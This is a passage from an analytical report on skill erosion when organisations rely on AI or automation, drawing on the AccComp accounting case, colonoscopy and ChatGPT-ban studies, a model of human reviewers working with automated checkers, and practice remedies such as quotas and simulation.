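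Replacing one model with another keeps the service running but doesn't make people independent of AI. Shelby's Tier 2 groups components that another model could replace with those that people or fixed rules could replace. That makes sense when the aim is continuity, but the difference matters for decision authority, because an approver who distrusts AI proposals gains little from switching suppliers, especially if both models accept the same forged invoice. A second supplier does help the company refuse a price increase or an unwelcome change to the first model.

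Removing the AI for a few days as a test doesn't remove its influence. Frimpong (2026) argues in *AI Debris* that an AI's categories and scores often remain in an organisation's records and routines after the AI has gone. The paper is mostly conceptual. In a hypothetical accounts payable test, clerks might still trust the "low risk" labels that the AI had attached to suppliers, and so repeat its mistakes by hand.

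Companies do some work only because AI made it cheap, and failing to do that work by hand may not matter. The invented department owes all 400 payments, so it needs a way to make them without the AI. Cigna, by contrast, reportedly used to pay many small claims unchecked. If it switched off PxDx and had to examine every unmatched claim by hand, it would probably fail a test based on volume, but it could go back to paying the small claims unchecked. The patients would get their money at Cigna's expense. A removal test should therefore count the payments, answers and decisions that people are owed, and leave out tasks the company could stop doing.

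## Whether people can still do the work without the AI

The invented department can keep working for three days without its AI only if its four clerks can still prepare a payment in 9 minutes. Clerks who rarely prepare payments may become slower, forget some of the steps, or never learn them. Few researchers have been able to observe a workplace that lost its automation. The most complete study is of accountants who had relied on a program for years and then had to do its work themselves.

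### The accountants who lost their software

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) first described the case, and *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) added more interviews. The firm, referred to as AccComp, is a Finnish company with nearly 1,000 employees that keeps accounts for other companies. Part of its work is fixed-asset accounting, which is recording how buildings, machines and vehicles lose value over time. This is difficult in Finland because a company may record one amount of depreciation in its accounts and a different amount for tax. If nobody tracks the differences, they build up over the years and become hard to trace.

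A specialised program did most of this work. Accountants entered an asset's price and depreciation method, and the program calculated the figures, filled in a copy of the tax form and drafted answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. Its supplier updated it whenever the law changed. The program apparently followed fixed rules and hardly ever made mistakes, so the accountants had less reason to check it than people working with current AI do.

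The accountants were still legally responsible for the reports, but they stopped examining them. When the tax office had a question, one accountant copied the program's answer into her reply. The program could show how it had reached each figure, but they rarely looked. AccComp had appointed one of the accountants to attend outside training and teach the others. A colleague recalled tuning out during the internal sessions because the program would apply the new rules anyway.

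In 2015, managers replaced the program and the main accounting system with a single new system to simplify IT, not because the program had failed. The new system had no function for fixed assets, so the accountants went back to spreadsheets. The accountant who had taught the others left soon afterwards. Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking why figures in the balance sheets didn't match. The old program had automatically allocated the differences between accounting and tax depreciation, and nobody had done so since. One accountant said they hadn't even known they had to do this. Another said the people choosing the new system had dropped the function as a "luxury feature" without realising what it was.

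AccComp had to hire consultants from the old program's supplier, who reconstructed the missing figures and produced correct tax reports. To relearn the task, the accountants studied tax law and the program's manual. They also looked up old client records and worked out the program's method from its figures. The firm ran workshops, had the accountants write manuals and made outside training compulsory. By mid-2017, roughly two years after the replacement, their skills were clearly improving.

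The two papers describe the same event, so they count as one case. Both name AccComp and the 2015 replacement, they share several quotations, and both list follow-up interviews lasting 55, 51 and 48 minutes. AccComp had used the program for over a decade according to the 2018 paper, but for seven years according to the 2023 paper, so the case is a poor guide to how quickly skills fade.

It also rests on the memories of four people who experienced the loss, and nobody tested their skills before or after. One of them had never done the task by hand before the program arrived, so she had never acquired the skill. A refresher course may be enough for someone who used to know a task, but she needed to learn it from the beginning. In any firm that keeps its automation for long enough, most of the staff will be in her position.

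Part of the failure was due to missing information rather than a lack of skill. Even expert accountants might have overlooked the allocation if they had assumed the new system performed it. Before replacing an automated system, a company can reduce this risk with little effort by listing every step the system performs.

### Why nobody noticed

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss of skill as a feedback loop. People rely on automation because a task is burdensome. When the automation works well, they no longer follow what it does, keep up with the rules or check its results. Their skills then decline, which makes the task harder to do by hand and gives them more reason to rely on the automation. Managers see good results and have no reason to insist on training, and the lack of training speeds up the decline. The loss goes unnoticed while the automation is running because nobody needs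 the skills.

The researchers inferred this loop from interviews, starting from a general pattern in systems theory. Professional accountants who reviewed the model found it relevant to their work, but the researchers did not measure how strongly any step affects the next. The loop is more useful for explaining why AccComp's precautions failed than for predicting how fast another firm would lose its skills. AccComp had a built-in explanation function, an in-house expert and training sessions, but nobody had to use any of them.

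### Colonoscopy without AI

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at several centres that had introduced it to help spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reports that the share of these procedures in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 percent before the AI was introduced to 22.4 percent afterwards.

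This is a fall of about a fifth, but the study was observational, so the patients may have changed as well as the doctors. Doctors who find an adenoma in 71 percent of the patients who have one would see their detection rate fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, with no change in skill, if the share of patients with an adenoma fell from 40 to about 31.5 percent. That would be a large change, but it could happen if doctors started using the AI mainly for patients at higher risk. Doctors may also have looked less carefully once they were used to the AI's help. That would be as bad for patients as a loss of skill, but more practice might not fix it.

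### Four days without chatbots

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is a study of frequent users of AI chatbots in South Korea who were asked to stop using them for four working days. The ten people in the final sample, six of them students, kept diaries and gave interviews afterwards.

They found searching the web slow, put off some tasks and accepted lower quality in others. One stopped polishing the English in her emails to her professor. Another found that research took so much longer that she changed her schedule or worked overtime. They were also reluctant to ask other people for help, though some who did found it more useful than a chatbot. Several felt that they understood their work better or that it was more their own. All ten said that chatbots had held back their skills, and a junior developer described himself as someone "who can't even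 catch a bug".

These are opinions about skill, since the researchers did not test anyone's performance and had no comparison group. Oh and colleagues warn against reading the difficulties as lost skill, and attribute them to people having organised their work around instant help. Participants also knew they would get their chatbots back within days, so it made sense to postpone hard tasks. One said she wouldn't have joined the study if she'd had a coding assignment due that week, so the study probably missed some of the worst difficulties. If a company announces a short test in which it removes the AI, its staff may also postpone difficult work.

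### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Italy's data-protection authority had ChatGPT blocked in the country for four weeks from the end of March 2023. Two groups of economists and information-systems researchers used the ban to study programmers on GitHub. Both compared the change in Italian users' activity with the change in other European countries over the same period.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) followed more than 36,000 users for four working days before and four after the ChatGPT ban took effect. Less experienced developers produced more and better code without ChatGPT. They were about 10 percent more likely to produce something on a given day during the first two working days, but the effect then shrank. Experienced developers' total output hardly changed, though they completed slightly fewer routine tasks such as fixing bugs.

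Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They followed 88,022 users for 16 weeks, including the four weeks after the ban ended. Losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4 percent, and less experienced developers benefited most from having it. Bonabi and colleagues think the earlier study was too short to detect the effect, because software projects go through cycles of design, coding, testing and feedback that take longer than four days.

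This is plausible, but the studies also differed in other ways. Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether a developer produced anything on a given day, whereas Bonabi and colleagues counted each developer's contributions per week. The two studies also used different comparison countries. ChatGPT's low accuracy at the time may explain some of the early improvement. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test by Kabir and colleagues in which 52 percent of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were incorrect, so beginners may have saved time by no longer having to repair such answers. Losing access to a current model would probably save them less time in this way.

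The ban provides little evidence about lost skill in either case. ChatGPT had been public for only four months, and neither study tested how well developers could program unaided. Developers could also use other AI tools or get around the ban, although Bonabi and colleagues found it unlikely that this affected their results much. They found that developers without ChatGPT started using 8.4 percent fewer new programming languages, which suggests that AI can help people learn. But someone who uses a new language with ChatGPT's help may not be able to use it alone.

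### Telling lost skill from other causes

| What people lost | What researchers measured | Explanations other than lost skill |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting software | Memories of errors and relearning | Nobody had listed the program's steps, and the in-house expert left |
| AI for colonoscopy | Adenomas found in procedures without AI | Different patients, or less careful looking |
| Chatbots, for four days | Diaries and interviews | People waited for the chatbots to return, or had lost old habits |
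| ChatGPT, for four weeks | Public coding activity | People lost a helpful tool but kept their skills |

AccComp is the best evidence of lost skill, though it is a single case based on interviews. Its accountants had strong reasons to get the figures right but still needed consultants and months of study. The colonoscopy study's measurement is more relevant because it recorded how well people detected something without AI.

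A company can separate the causes more easily than these researchers could, because it can choose which cases to test. It could give its clerks 50 old invoices before introducing the AI, and another 50 of similar difficulty a year later with the AI switched off. If a clerk takes 15 minutes per invoice on the first morning of the second test but 9 minutes by the third day, she had probably only lost the habit. If she does better when her manager stresses that the results matter, lack of effort was part of the cause. If she still matches invoices to the wrong orders when she has enough time and is trying hard, she has lost the skill or never had it.

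### Why a better checker can leave weaker people

AccComp's managers did not realise that skills were declining. Gan and Gan, an economist and a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describe how a company could knowingly let the same thing happen. In their model, people look for errors with the help of an automated checker, such as an AI that marks suspicious invoices for an approver. The company knows that skills fade without training and practice, and it can pay for both. In the main version, it also bears the full cost of every error that gets through.

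The model uses signal detection theory's two bell curves, one for right proposals and one for wrong ones. The distance between their centres is called d′, and a larger d′ means that reviewers can tell right from wrong more easily. Gan and Gan assume that

(d′)² = B + K + G

where B is what an untrained person can contribute, K is the skill that people have from training and practice, and G is what the checker adds. B is 0.25, and G falls to zero when the checker fails. Reviewers reject 5 percent of right proposals in every case.

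Extra skill raises the detection rate less when the checker is strong. If K is 0.48, one more unit of skill adds only about 0.2 percentage points with a strong checker (G = 16), compared with about 10 points with a weak one (G = 2.25). A company that buys the strong checker therefore has less reason to pay for training, but if that checker fails, the extra unit of skill would add about 16 points.

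The table shows the outcome when each company chooses the amount of training and practice that minimises its total expected cost. The figures are illustrative, based on parameters that Gan and Gan chose rather than on measurements of real reviewers. A "period" has no fixed length.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Human skill (K) | Detection while it works | Detection when it first fails | Detection 10 periods later |
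|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | All | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | None | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The company with the strong checker catches almost every error until the checker fails, and then misses nearly four in five. It recovers most of the difference within ten periods because it starts retraining immediately. Its choice still makes financial sense. Over a long history that includes failures, it misses an average of 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the company with the weak checker. During failures, it misses 41.3 percent, compared with 23.0 percent for the other company.

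The two explanations call for different remedies. If managers have overlooked the loss of skill, as they did at AccComp, measuring it may be enough to make them act. If they have calculated that maintaining the skill isn't worth the cost, measurement won't change their minds, and someone would have to set a minimum level of skill. In the illustration, requiring the company to detect at least half of all errors whenever the checker fails raises its costs by about 15 percent with the strong checker and doesn't raise them with the other two checkers.

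The incentive to keep skills is even weaker when the harm falls on someone else. If a company with the medium checker bears only 30 percent of the harm, it detects 23 percent of errors when the checker first fails, instead of 50 percent.

The model's main assumption is that people and the checker contribute separate evidence. If both would accept the same forged invoice, they will catch fewer errors together than the formula predicts. Skilled people may also get more out of a good checker than unskilled people, in which case a better checker could make training more valuable. Gan and Gan acknowledge both possibilities and say that no existing evidence isolates the process they describe. The model is best read as a reason to test people without the checker, since good results with it can hide a weak ability to work without it.

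### A promise to retrain is not a reserve

A company may plan to train people once its checker fails, but those people can't help until the training takes effect. Suppose that reviewers need a skill level of 1 to meet the company's target, that they lose 10 percent of their skill each period, and that new training takes four periods to work. They have to cover the period in which the checker fails and the next three. With a starting level of 1, they would be down to 0.73 by the last of these. To stay at or above 1 throughout, they need to start at

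1 / 0.9³ ≈ 1.37

These numbers are also illustrative. The reserve can be smaller if working without the checker gives staff useful practice, or if training is already under way when the checker fails. The invented department has far less time, because 600 payments are overdue after three days. A two-week course started on the first day of an outage would help only with the backlog.

Some responses are faster than training. Reviewers can become stricter. In the illustration with the strong checker, rejecting 20 percent of correct proposals instead of 5 percent raises detection at the start of a failure from 21.5 to 50.6 percent. In the invented department, the same change would send about 37 more correct payments a day back to clerks who were already falling behind. The company could also postpone large payments or bring in outside help, as AccComp did. If one of these responses would reliably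 work in time, the company may not need a reserve of skill.

### Quotas, rotation and simulation

The law requires regular practice in some industries. Gan and Gan summarise the US rules for nuclear reactor operators, who must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. Operators who fall short need 40 hours of supervised work before they resume. All operators also take an operating test and practise specified abnormal events every year, using a simulator where necessary. To fly a given type of aircraft, an airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in that type in the previous 90 days.

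Recent practice may matter more than long experience. In an observational study of 126 airline pilots, cited by Gan and Gan, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) found that recent flying predicted performance on a manual approach better than total flight experience. Casner and colleagues (2014) found that pilots who relied on automation kept their ability to handle the controls better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. Clerks may likewise remember how to enter a payment but forget how to work out which order an unclear invoice belongs to, so practice should include unclear invoices.

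Encouraging people to practice a skill seems to achieve little if no one measures whether they do. In 2013, the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the regulator was poorly equipped to determine how often pilots did so.

A company could adapt these rules in several ways. The costs below are for the four clerks in the invented department, at €40 an hour.

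| Remedy | What each clerk does without the AI | Monthly cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota | Prepares 25 real payments a month | €600 | Clerks may choose the easy ones |
| Rotation | Works one week in every quarter | €2,000 | Mistakes affect real suppliers, and rare cases may not come up |
| Simulation | Spends half a day each quarter on prepared cases | €200, plus preparing the cases | Prepared cases may not resemble real ones |

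A quota is easy to enforce and may take little work for what it achieves. If clerks would otherwise slow down from 9 to 15 minutes per payment, a quota that prevented this would let the department last 3 days in an outage instead of 2.1. Nobody has measured whether 25 payments a month would be enough.

Rotation costs more, but it preserves access and contacts as well as skill. A clerk who works a whole week without AI will find out whether her login still works and whom to ask about an unclear order. But she might not encounter a task that arises only at the end of the financial year. AccComp's missing allocation could have gone unnoticed through many ordinary weeks of rotation, because the accountants didn't know the step existed.

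Simulation is better suited to rare cases, since a trainer can include a year-end adjustment or a forged letter in every session. In medical education, McGaghie and colleagues (2011) found that simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training did. Gan and Gan caution that a company still has to check whether its exercises cover the range of its real cases. The invented department could reasonably combine a quota for ordinary payments with simulation for rare ones, at about €800 a month plus preparation. Two additional clerks would cost €600 a day.

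Each of these remedies measures how much people practise, not how well they perform. The department should also test its clerks and approvers without AI, using seeded errors for the approvers. Small tests will reveal only large losses of skill. Gan and Gan calculate that, in their illustration, a test with 100 wrong and 100 right cases is too imprecise to detect a typical loss over a single period. Repeating the test every year and combining several people's results would make it more useful.

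### Skills worth losing

People have always let some skills go when technology replaced them. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues give the examples of handwriting replaced by typing and manual gears replaced by automatic ones. Keeping every obsolete skill would be wasteful because it would take time away from learning useful ones. A graduate student in the diary study argued that learning to code without AI was not worth the effort because she was a researcher, not a developer, and would probably never have to do it.

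AccComp's accountants could have argued similarly that they had been right to rely on the program and that the managers' mistake was removing it. Fixed-asset work was tedious and unprofitable by hand, and the program did it better than they had. The firm's accounting manager said that thin profit margins made automation "the way to go", though he also thought that the return to manual work had restored valuable know-how.

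The argument is strongest when there is another reliable way to do the work and nobody has to vouch for the result personally. AccComp met neither condition. Its accountants were legally responsible for figures they could not explain, and the firm had to buy help from the supplier whose program it had just dropped. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues point out that this dependence gives the supplier more bargaining power. It also limits the customer's freedom to change its own systems, even if the software never fails.

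The invented department could let its clerks forget how to copy invoice details by hand if an ordinary scanning program could do it during an outage. But its approvers should still know how to find out who owns a new bank account, because they need that skill to reject fraudulent payments even when the AI is running normally.
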